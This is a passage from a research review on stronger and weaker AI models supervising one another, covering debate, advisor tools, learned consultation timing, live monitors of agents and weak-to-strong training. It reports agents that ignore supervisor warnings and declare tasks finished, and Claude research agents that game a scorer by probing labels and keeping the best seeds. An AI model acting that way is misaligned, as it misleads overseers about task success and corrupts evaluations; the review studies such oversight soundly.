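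Counting every objection would also have meant rejecting many correct proofs, since individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them. A different set of 12 checks, which accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it, raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three collections of proofs. Naik and colleagues conclude that the smaller models already had much of the necessary ability but did not use it reliably.

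### A strong critic and a weaker judge

Even when a strong model finds an error, someone has to act on its objection. In a critique loop that is the actor. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave the job to a weaker judge, which had to decide whether a strong model's answer was right. They compared two arrangements:

- **Consultancy.** The strong model answers and then argues for its answer.
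- **Debate.** A second copy of the strong model also reads the answer, agrees or disagrees with it, and explains why. The judge reads both sides.

The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. In both arrangements, the judge could see the problem and the answer, so the critic had no hidden information to reveal.

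The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Headroom is the critic's solo score minus the judge's. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

| Task | Critic / judge | Headroom | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
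|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 8.7 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate clearly helped three judges and made no measurable difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the first judge did better in consultancy and its gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points, but the gain remained significant.

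All five critics were better at judging answers than at producing them, so that ability alone can't explain why debate failed in two of the pairs. The pairs differed in whether the critic judged answers better than the weaker model did without any argument. In the two failed pairs, the critic had almost no such advantage: 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-35B over Qwen3-4B, and slightly less than zero for gpt-oss-120b over gpt-oss-20b.

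In the successful pairs, the judge improved mainly by approving fewer wrong answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a programming problem about building a tree with a given total of subtree sizes. The solution treated some impossible totals as possible. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and approved the solution. The critic pointed out that a tree with n nodes must have a total of at least 2n − 1, so no tree with 3 nodes can have a total of 3. The judge checked this and rejected the solution.

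In one failed case, the critic correctly identified that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed the program as having a special rule for n = 0, and it rejected the objection.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate needs both a critic with better judgement and a judge that checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. They also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

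In the successful pairs, removing every rebuttal after the first objection made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. With a critic present, those judges scored within three points of the critic itself, so using the critic's verdict directly would have worked about as well. Similarly, sending a question straight to the stronger model often works better than having it supervise a weaker one. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that people may not trust the stronger model, but these critics chose their own side and had no incentive to mislead.

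### Headroom and detection

These results support the idea that a supervisor finds errors better when it is much more capable than the actor, partly because a weak actor's mistakes are easier to see. A strong supervisor also solves more problems correctly, so it wrongly flags fewer of the actor's correct answers, at least when the problems are not too hard for it.

Headroom is a poor substitute for measuring detection, especially when the headroom is small. In the code experiments, there was a clear gain with 8.5 points of headroom but almost none with 8.7. Headroom also doesn't reflect how closely the two models are related, whether the answers are easy to check, or how strict the supervisor's instructions make it. A developer can measure detection directly by giving the supervisor a sample of the actor's answers already known to be right or wrong, then counting the errors it misses and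 the right answers it rejects.

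## Agents that consult a stronger model during a task

Most of the supervisors described so far commented on a finished answer. An agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching the web, editing files or running programs, before it has an answer, and a stronger model can advise it during those steps.

Mistakes do more damage in a long task because later steps build on them. An agent with a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it never corrects has only a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without one. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe how one agent can save a false statement to memory and mislead every agent that reads it later. Long tasks also produce evidence, such as a program crash or a failed test, which the stronger model can use instead of its own impression of the answer. Someone also has to decide when the agent should ask for advice,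 since asking at every step could cost as much as running the stronger model throughout.

Lin and colleagues use fixed rules to determine when a supervisor steps in. It does so when a tool reports an error, when an agent repeats itself (by scrolling through a page instead of searching it, for example), or when a tool returns too much text. On GAIA, a test of research and web-browsing tasks, this reduced the use of tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill, by 30%, while accuracy stayed at 50.9%. The agents and the supervisor both ran mainly on GPT-4.1, so the reduction didn't depend on a stronger model.

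### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026 Anthropic released a tool that lets an agent decide when to consult a stronger model. Anthropic calls the actor the executor and the supervisor the advisor. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the executor runs the whole task and consults the advisor when it meets a decision it can't reasonably make. The advisor reads the work so far and replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens. The advisor can't use tools or write to the user.

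The actor's call to the advisor contains no message. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the advisor automatically receives the full record, including whatever the actor has just written, so an actor with a particular question has to write it in the record before calling.

Anthropic's two main results used Claude Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 programming problems in nine languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points and the cost per task fell by 11.9%.

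The BrowseComp result is the more reliable of the two. Haiku ran with thinking switched off and without Anthropic's special prompt in both runs, and a gain of 21.5 points on 1,266 problems is too large to be chance. A run with Haiku as its own advisor would show how much of the gain came from Opus's ability and how much from stopping to plan. Haiku with Opus as advisor still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, which puts Sonnet at about 58% if Anthropic means a relative difference, but it cost 85% less than Sonnet.

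Without the advisor, Sonnet used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason before it acts. With the advisor, it had thinking switched off and used a prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Switching off thinking could explain part of the saving, and the prompt could explain part of the gain, which was only about eight problems in 300.

The two gains come from different tests, so the difference between them is weak evidence about headroom. But Anthropic's documentation states that the benefit shrinks as the actor's ability approaches the advisor's. It also advises against the tool for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work where every step needs the stronger model. In a later example, Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes a substantial improvement on SWE-Bench Pro when Claude Fable 5 advised Sonnet 5.

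#### Asking too late and too early

The documentation also reports that a short reminder raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points when Haiku had not consulted the advisor in its first turn. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's success rate.

Reminders could also come too early. On tasks where the actor would normally first consult the advisor at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. According to Anthropic, the advisor has little to read at that stage, and the early call can replace a better one. The best time to consult also depends on the task. A prompt that made Haiku consult the advisor before changing any file raised its success rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered it by about 4 points on a web-browsing test.

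Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests consulting the advisor in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before committing to an approach, when the same error keeps returning, and before declaring the task complete. Schmalbach, a software developer who tried the tool there, gives a plausible reason for this timing. Much of a coding agent's work is searching and following conventions, and the serious mistakes, such as picking the wrong abstraction or ending an investigation too early, happen at a few decision points.

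Opus's slight loss makes sense if a strong actor has less to gain from good advice and just as much to lose from bad advice. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) expresses this trade-off in a formula. Let A be the actor's accuracy alone, T the probability that the advice is trustworthy, g the actor's accuracy with trustworthy advice, and d the accuracy it loses when the advice is unreliable. If the actor consults, its expected accuracy is

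T·g + (1 − T)(A − d)

Setting this equal to A gives the lowest T at which consulting pays:

T = d / (g − A + d)

Suppose g is 90% and d is 10 points. An actor that is right 50% of the time on its own should consult if the advice has at least a 20% chance of being trustworthy. If the actor is right 80% of the time on its own, that chance should be at least 50%.

### A separate program that decides when to ask

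An agent that misjudges its own work will also misjudge when it needs help. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) therefore used ARIA, a small program separate from both models, to decide when the actor should consult the supervisor. The actor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the supervisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.

ARIA works as follows:

1. **The agent reaches a contact point.** This happens before each new instruction to the actor, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result.
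2. **ARIA classifies the situation.** It records how far the task has got (four stages), whether the latest output was clean, contained an error or didn't exist (three options), and whether the supervisor has already given advice (two options). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states.
3. **ARIA looks up the state in a table,** which tells it to consult or stay silent. It can consult at most four times per task.
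4. **If it consults, the supervisor reads the full record and recommends next steps.** The advice becomes part of the actor's next instruction. If the supervisor objects just before delivery, the actor gets one more round of revision.

ARIA fills in the table by trial and error. Each training run earns a return of

G = Y − pN

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, N is the number of consultations, and p is the price of one consultation. On the programming test p was about 0.029, so a success after three consultations earned 0.91. For every state, ARIA compares the average return that followed consulting with the average that followed silence, counting only consultations from that point on, and keeps the better choice. Roughly speaking, advice has to raise the chance of success by three percentage points to be worth its price.

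Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 customer-service tasks from the telecom part of τ²-bench. They ran every task three times. The table gives the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the cost of one pass through the test.

| Who decides when to consult | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
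|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (actor alone) | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| The agent's own planning model | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| Chance | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| Every contact point, up to four | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| Fixed triggers | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
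| Nobody (supervisor alone) | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

Dividing ARIA's gain by the headroom gives the performance gap recovered, or PGR. The figures below use unrounded scores.

| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | 44.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Gain | 30.0 | 13.3 | 20.8 |
| PGR | 68.2% | 44.4% | 80.6% |
| Cost compared with the supervisor alone | 48.1% | 40.9% | 34.5% |

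The headroom depends on more than the choice of model, because the supervisor also reasoned at higher effort than the actor, Gemini 3 Flash. Letting the actor think for longer might have removed some of the difference between them.

#### What timing contributed

The best evidence that timing matters comes from comparing ARIA with a version that consulted the stronger model at random times. On SWE-bench, ARIA solved 20 percentage points more tasks than the random version, although both used the same models, received the same kind of advice, and consulted about equally often (2.78 and 2.53 times per task). ARIA's advantage was smaller on the other benchmarks: 4 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.5 points on τ²-bench, where the random version also received 12% less advice.

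The agent's own planning model consulted the stronger model too rarely, only 0.41 times per task on SWE-bench, and 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work, compared with 47% of ARIA's. Its few requests still added 11 points, at about the same cost per extra solved task as ARIA's. Anthropic similarly found that actors tend to consult too rarely on coding tasks.

The fixed triggers come from Anthropic's recommendations, so that row is the closest thing here to an independent test of the advisor tool's timing. However, the test used Google's models, and the actor didn't use its own judgement about when to consult. On SWE-bench, the triggers recovered 53% of the headroom without any training, and ARIA solved only about three more tasks in 50 than they did. The two tied on Terminal-Bench, although each solved 12 runs that the other failed.

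Consulting at every contact point did worse than ARIA on SWE-bench partly because consultations were limited to four. Tasks there averaged between five and six contact points, so the agent would often reach the limit before the last one. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, the score rose by 20.7 points to 54.7%, above ARIA's, at a cost of about $28. Constant advice therefore did no harm on this test, and the lower score under the limit of four probably came from missing advice at the last contact point. On τ²-bench, however, raising the limit lowered the score.

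On SWE-bench, ARIA learned to consult its supervisor late, with 53.5% of consultations coming just before delivery. Sowietzki and colleagues could estimate the value of these consultations because ARIA had made some of its choices at random during training. When the latest output looked clean and the supervisor had not yet given advice, consulting before delivery raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a 95% range of 15 to 85. A consultation at that point is close to the standard loop of draft, critique and revision. Some of the benefit may come from the extra round of revision itself, which the experiment never tested without advice.

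On τ²-bench, 82% of the consultations came at or after the fourth contact point but before delivery. Advice is presumably less useful once the conversation with the customer is over. ARIA's three training runs produced rather different tables on each test, so the detailed policies are less reliable than the overall scores.

Raising the price of advice lowered both ARIA's cost and its performance. On SWE-bench, a price 3.5 times higher reduced the number of consultations from 2.78 to 2.03 and the score from 48.0% to 34.0%. Sowietzki and colleagues calculated the policy for the higher price from the original training runs, without retraining ARIA.

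ARIA's training tasks were also filtered. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran both models on 100 candidate tasks and dropped those that neither could solve. They filtered the Terminal-Bench training set in a similar way. ARIA therefore learned mostly from tasks where help was either unnecessary or likely to work. The test tasks were separate and unfiltered.

### Advice that the actor ignored

Better timing exposed another weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each failed run by its main cause, and a human reader agreed on 35 of 40 runs. The table shows the share of SWE-bench failures attributed to each of two causes.

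| Who decides when to consult | Result not properly checked | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (actor alone) | 86% | none given |
| The agent's own planning model | 83% | 0% |
| Chance | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed triggers | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

An actor working alone typically failed because it submitted faulty work without checking it well. Failures with ARIA more often occurred because the actor did nothing about a fault the supervisor had noticed. In several runs identified in the human check, the supervisor's last message warned that the work was off track. The actor received the warning each time but made no correction and declared the task finished.

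Part of the rise is unavoidable, because an actor can't ignore advice it never received, and once good advice has rescued some runs, more of the remaining failures will be ones where advice didn't work. The share was highest, at 71%, when the agent consulted up to ten times, and that version solved more tasks than ARIA.

ARIA's 58% is still a large number of runs, about 45 of its 150 on SWE-bench, and it solved only 21 fewer than the supervisor did alone. Following the advice would not have fixed all 45, since the supervisor fails 38% of the tasks. But if it had fixed half of them, the pair would have matched the supervisor.

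The actor's tendency to ignore advice resembles the friction that Jiang and colleagues found with nearly perfect feedback, and it varies just as much by task. On τ²-bench, the actor ignored advice in fewer than 7% of cases at every stage. Advice to check a customer's data plan may be easier to follow than advice to rethink a patch the actor treats as finished.

According to Sowietzki and colleagues, SWE-Protégé (Kon et al., 2026) aims to teach the actor, a small programming agent, to recognise when it needs an expert and then to act on the expert's guidance. ARIA leaves the actor unchanged, so it can improve the timing of advice but not how the actor uses it.

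### Supervisors that watch and interrupt

A supervisor can also watch an agent continuously and step in without being asked. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures whether this helps, using a simulated back office for an online shop where agents pay refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. The simulation can return exactly to any earlier moment, so the researchers could test what would have happened without the supervisor.

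Before each irreversible action, the supervisor receives a record of the run so far. It can let the action proceed or replace it, but it can intervene only once per run and has no information about how the run will end. After an intervention, the simulation restores the moment before the action, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The supervisor's effect is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

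One run shows why the placebo matters. An agent handling a claim for late deliveries failed to send the customer a complete email. Canale and Soulis asked several models to correct the finished run. Grok 4.7 replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo (+80 percentage points). Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the last refund, one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five, compared with three successes in five with its original action (−60 percentage points).

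The live test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention. False alarms are interventions in runs that would have succeeded.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Tokens per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 (8%) | 5,906 |
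| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 (4%) | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 1,008 |

The top two supervisors are too close to rank, and only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors are statistically significant. These two also wrote by far the most at each check.

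Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs. They differed more in how often the intervention fixed the problem. That detection rate could be misleading, because the failing runs came from three weaker agents and most of the successful ones from a stronger agent, so supervisors might have been reacting to an agent's style instead of its errors. Canale and Soulis tested for this by adding successful runs from the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of those, a lower rate than on the stronger agent's runs, which suggests they were judging the work.

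False alarms did almost no damage in this simulation because the agents usually completed the task anyway. They would matter more in ordinary use, where most runs succeed, than in the test, where 71% were heading for failure. If only 5% were heading for failure and the rates stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would be about 2.4 points and GPT-6 Luna's about 0.6.

#### Explaining a failure and preventing it

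GPT-6.1 Sol ranked last as a live supervisor (+30.6) but among the best at correcting the same runs afterwards (+45.2), when it could see the whole record and knew that the run had failed. The difference between its two scores was significant. The other three models tested in both settings showed no clear difference between the two.

The likely reason is that GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earlier than the other supervisors, on average about a third of the way through the run. In failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. Other supervisors more often replaced the faulty action.

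DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's result is the most relevant to headroom. It was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it came second largely by supervising itself. A model can apparently prevent many of its own mistakes by stopping to think hard before an irreversible action. Canale and Soulis similarly conclude that small models may be good enough for live supervision, but they tested only five supervisors in one simulated workplace.

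### Headroom, timing or uptake

Headroom doesn't explain why the gains differed across ARIA's three tests. Terminal-Bench had slightly more headroom than τ²-bench but a much smaller gain. The supervisor's ability still appears to limit the score an agent can reach by consulting it, since no version that used advice outscored the supervisor working alone.

On SWE-bench, timing made the largest measured difference. Advice at random moments raised the actor's score by 10 points, and choosing the moments added another 20. Much of the gain from timing came from not missing the final review, which a developer can guarantee with a simple rule. After that, the main obstacle seems to be getting the actor to follow the advice. It ignored advice in more than twice as many runs as the number of additional successes it needed to match the supervisor.

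An agent can still fail a task after being forced to accept one correction. In Canale and Soulis's test, the supervisor's chosen action always took effect, but even the best supervisors rescued fewer than half of the failing runs.

### When consultation is cheaper

Consultation saves money only if the actor does most of the work and rarely asks for advice. On SWE-bench, the actor alone cost $0.23 per task, the supervisor alone cost $0.92, and ARIA cost $0.44. About $0.14 of ARIA's cost was for advice, at roughly $0.05 per consultation, and another $0.08 was for the extra work that followed. Counting both, a task with about nine consultations would cost as much as using the supervisor throughout.

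Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task. The table shows each option's extra cost per extra task solved.

| Test | Cost per extra task solved, actor alone → ARIA | Cost per extra task solved, ARIA → supervisor alone |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | $0.71 | $3.40 |
| Terminal-Bench | $2.28 | $4.33 |
| τ²-bench | $0.32 | $7.37 |

ARIA is a better choice than using the supervisor throughout if solving a SWE-bench task is worth $2 to a developer, but the supervisor is the better choice if it is worth $5. Consultation helps most on τ²-bench, where the actor was already fairly good and usually followed advice.

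These figures leave out the cost of training ARIA, a cost that fixed triggers avoid. At the test prices, running both models on 100 candidate tasks and then completing 150 training runs would cost about $180. ARIA saves $0.48 per task compared with the supervisor alone, so it would take about 380 tasks to recover the training cost.

Limiting the length of advice can also reduce cost. In a small test on hard reasoning problems, Anthropic capped the advisor's output at 2,048 tokens per call, including its thinking, and average output fell to about a seventh without a detectable loss of quality. Continuous supervision is more expensive. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote about 79,000 tokens per run in Canale and Soulis's test, an expense that would be hard to justify when mistakes are easy to undo.

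Handing over the whole task avoids the problem of ignored advice, but it can waste the weaker model's work. Sowietzki and colleagues tested AutoMix, which restarts the task with the stronger model when the weaker model's answer fails a self-check. On SWE-bench, AutoMix solved 52.0% of tasks for $59.68. The stronger model alone solved more tasks and cost less. RouteLLM, which chooses a model before the work starts, solved 30.0% for $25.03. A bug report often doesn't reveal whether the fix is a typo correction or changes to many files, so *SWE-Router* lets the weaker model explore for a few turns before deciding whether to switch.

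A developer may not need a handover or an advisor. Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that a stronger model at low reasoning effort can cost less than a weaker one at high effort. On a coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost, partly because of lower prices. In a customer-service test, better instructions raised Sonnet 5's accuracy on the tickets used for tuning from 88.9% to 98.9% without raising the cost. Sowietzki and colleagues ran their supervisor only at high effort, so their results can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort would have been better value than ARIA.

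## Weaker supervisors and weak-to-strong generalisation

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one. In Ren and colleagues' linear-programming experiment, MiMo-V2.5 helped four actors that were all better solvers than itself. Such cases are relevant to whether people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The best-known research on that question uses labels instead of critiques.

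### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their answers. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, argued that those judgements will become unreliable once models produce work that people can't check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They tested a stand-in for that situation, with a small model in place of the human supervisor:

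1. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

A student that only copied its supervisor would get the supervisor's score and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned much from pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text, so the labels might only need to indicate which task to do.

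The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions (on ethics, sentiment and logical inference, for example), finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What happened with larger students |
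|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% across small gaps | PGR fell |
| Preferred replies | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low |

Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every combination, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. A wide gap between student and supervisor helped on the language questions but hurt on chess. This may be because language models learn less about chess than about sentiment from ordinary text, so weak labels would have less knowledge to bring out.

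In a method called bootstrapping, the smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised PGR on chess, but it helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all at predicting preferred replies.

### Letting the student disagree

Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language questions and 5 points on preferred replies, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

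Burns and colleagues' main remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training moves the student's prediction towards the weak label. The new loss adds a pull towards the student's own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

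Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 70% and the student at 20%, which rounds to "no". With α at 0.5, the two terms act like a single target of 35%. Training moves the student from 20% towards 35%, so its answer is still "no". Without the second term, training would move the student towards 70% and eventually change its answer to "yes".

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their own answers are less reliable. The formula treats a confident student the same way whether it is right or wrong.

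A different method worked best for predicting which replies people prefer. Before fine-tuning on the labels, the student was trained to predict the text of the conversations, without data on people's preferences. This raised PGR by another 10 to 20 points.

A further experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. They trained a linear classifier, with correct labels, to read the answers from a large model's internal activity. It reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. Two theoretical papers from May 2026 pursue this explanation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes weak-to-strong generalisation to features drawn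 out of the student's latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines the role of pretraining.

### When disagreement guarantees a gain

The main theoretical account comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, who published *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in 2024. It ties the student's improvement to its misfit, meaning how far the trained student still differs from the labels it learned from. Let w be the weak model's predictions, s the student's and t the true values, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between a and b. Then, under certain assumptions,

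d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. If the weak model's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof is geometric. Training picks s because, of all the functions the student can reach, it is the closest to w. Assume that the true function is also within reach, and that any blend of two reachable functions is reachable too. The direction from s to t must then make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from s to w. Otherwise, moving slightly from s towards t would bring the student closer to w, and s would not have been the closest. In a triangle with such an angle at s, Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

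d(w, t) ≥ d(w, s) + d(s, t)

Rearranging it gives the bound.

For example, if a student can only draw straight lines, and the truth is a straight line with the weak labels scattered around it, the student can't follow the scatter and ends up closer to the truth than the labels are. If the weak labels instead form a straight line with the wrong slope, the student reproduces that line exactly, so both the misfit and the gain are zero. The gain therefore depends on whether the supervisor's errors are of a kind the student can learn.

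The theorem makes strong assumptions. The condition about blends holds when training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed internal features, but not generally when it changes a whole neural network. The theorem also assumes squared error and enough data to find the best fit exactly. The bound covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. Disagreement has no value in itself, since a student that answered at random would often disagree with its supervisor.

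Burns and colleagues' measurements partly fit the theory. After ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is surprising because a larger model should be able to fit more kinds of error. The small amount of training data may explain this. Burns and colleagues expect that ordinary training with unlimited data would end in perfect imitation.

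*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a second account, based on the student's tendency to treat similar examples alike. If most wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, that tendency can override the wrong labels. Both accounts imply that a supervisor should not share the student's blind spots.

### Claude agents take up the problem

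*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used AI agents as the researchers and reported a much higher PGR than earlier methods had reached. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

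Several of the agents' methods extend the idea behind the confidence loss by giving the student's own view more weight:

- One method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model already groups them.
- Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion using Bayes' rule.
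- A third, with a PGR of 0.93, looks inside the strong model for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels. It can't tell which end of that direction means "better", so it uses the weak labels to decide. Later steps also use them to weight the training examples.

The weak model's most important contribution to the third method may be a single bit of information. *Trust Functions* (2026) also has the student learn when to trust its weak teacher, and describes the result as near-lossless.

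The 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to discover the correct label. A fairer test applied two of the methods to the new tasks of judging solutions in mathematics and in programming. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only in mathematics, because it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

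Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Sonnet's preferences between replies, at least as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

### Critiques from a weaker model

A weak supervisor that writes critiques doesn't have to give an answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the supervisor's job easier, since pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case to check may be enough for a useful critique.

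Their most striking example uses the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Alone, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of them and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. When the larger model revised its answers using the smaller model's criticism, its score rose to 75.0%. The headroom, which is the smaller model's solo score minus the larger one's, was −31.7 points, and the gain was +3.3 points.

That gain, from 43 problems to 45, could easily be due to chance, because Qwen3-8B gives different answers on different attempts. In two independent attempts, it solved 81.7% of the problems at least once. The experiment also has no condition in which Qwen3-8B revises without a critique or criticises itself, so it can't show whether the weaker model contributed anything.

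More informative tests used Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, as the actor and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, as the supervisor. With a single answer per question, critique raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50.5% to 52.0%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%. The larger gain on IFEval makes sense, because a model that can't answer a graduate-level science question may still notice that a reply is too long.

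To test whether the quality of the critique mattered, Jin and colleagues ran up to 16 separate rounds of answer, critique and revision on each question. They then picked one critique per question and applied it to all the answers. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer right, if there was such a critique, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer wrong. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was right.

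| Feedback | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the whole benefit of feedback, so their content evidently mattered. On IFEval, feedback raised the actor's score by 13 points in total, and the worst critiques still raised it by 10. Most of that gain probably comes from trying the instructions again.

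The controls also have problems. The best critiques helped answers they were not written for, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that good critiques generalise. But each critique was reused only on answers to the same question, so one that named the right option would help those answers too, and the experiment used no masking to prevent this. The single-round IFEval results are also inconsistent. With only one critique to choose from, the best, random and worst critiques should be the same, yet the scores range from 68.3% to 73.8%. Unless the critiques were chosen from a larger pool, scores can differ by five points even when the critiques are the same.

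#### Training on the critiques

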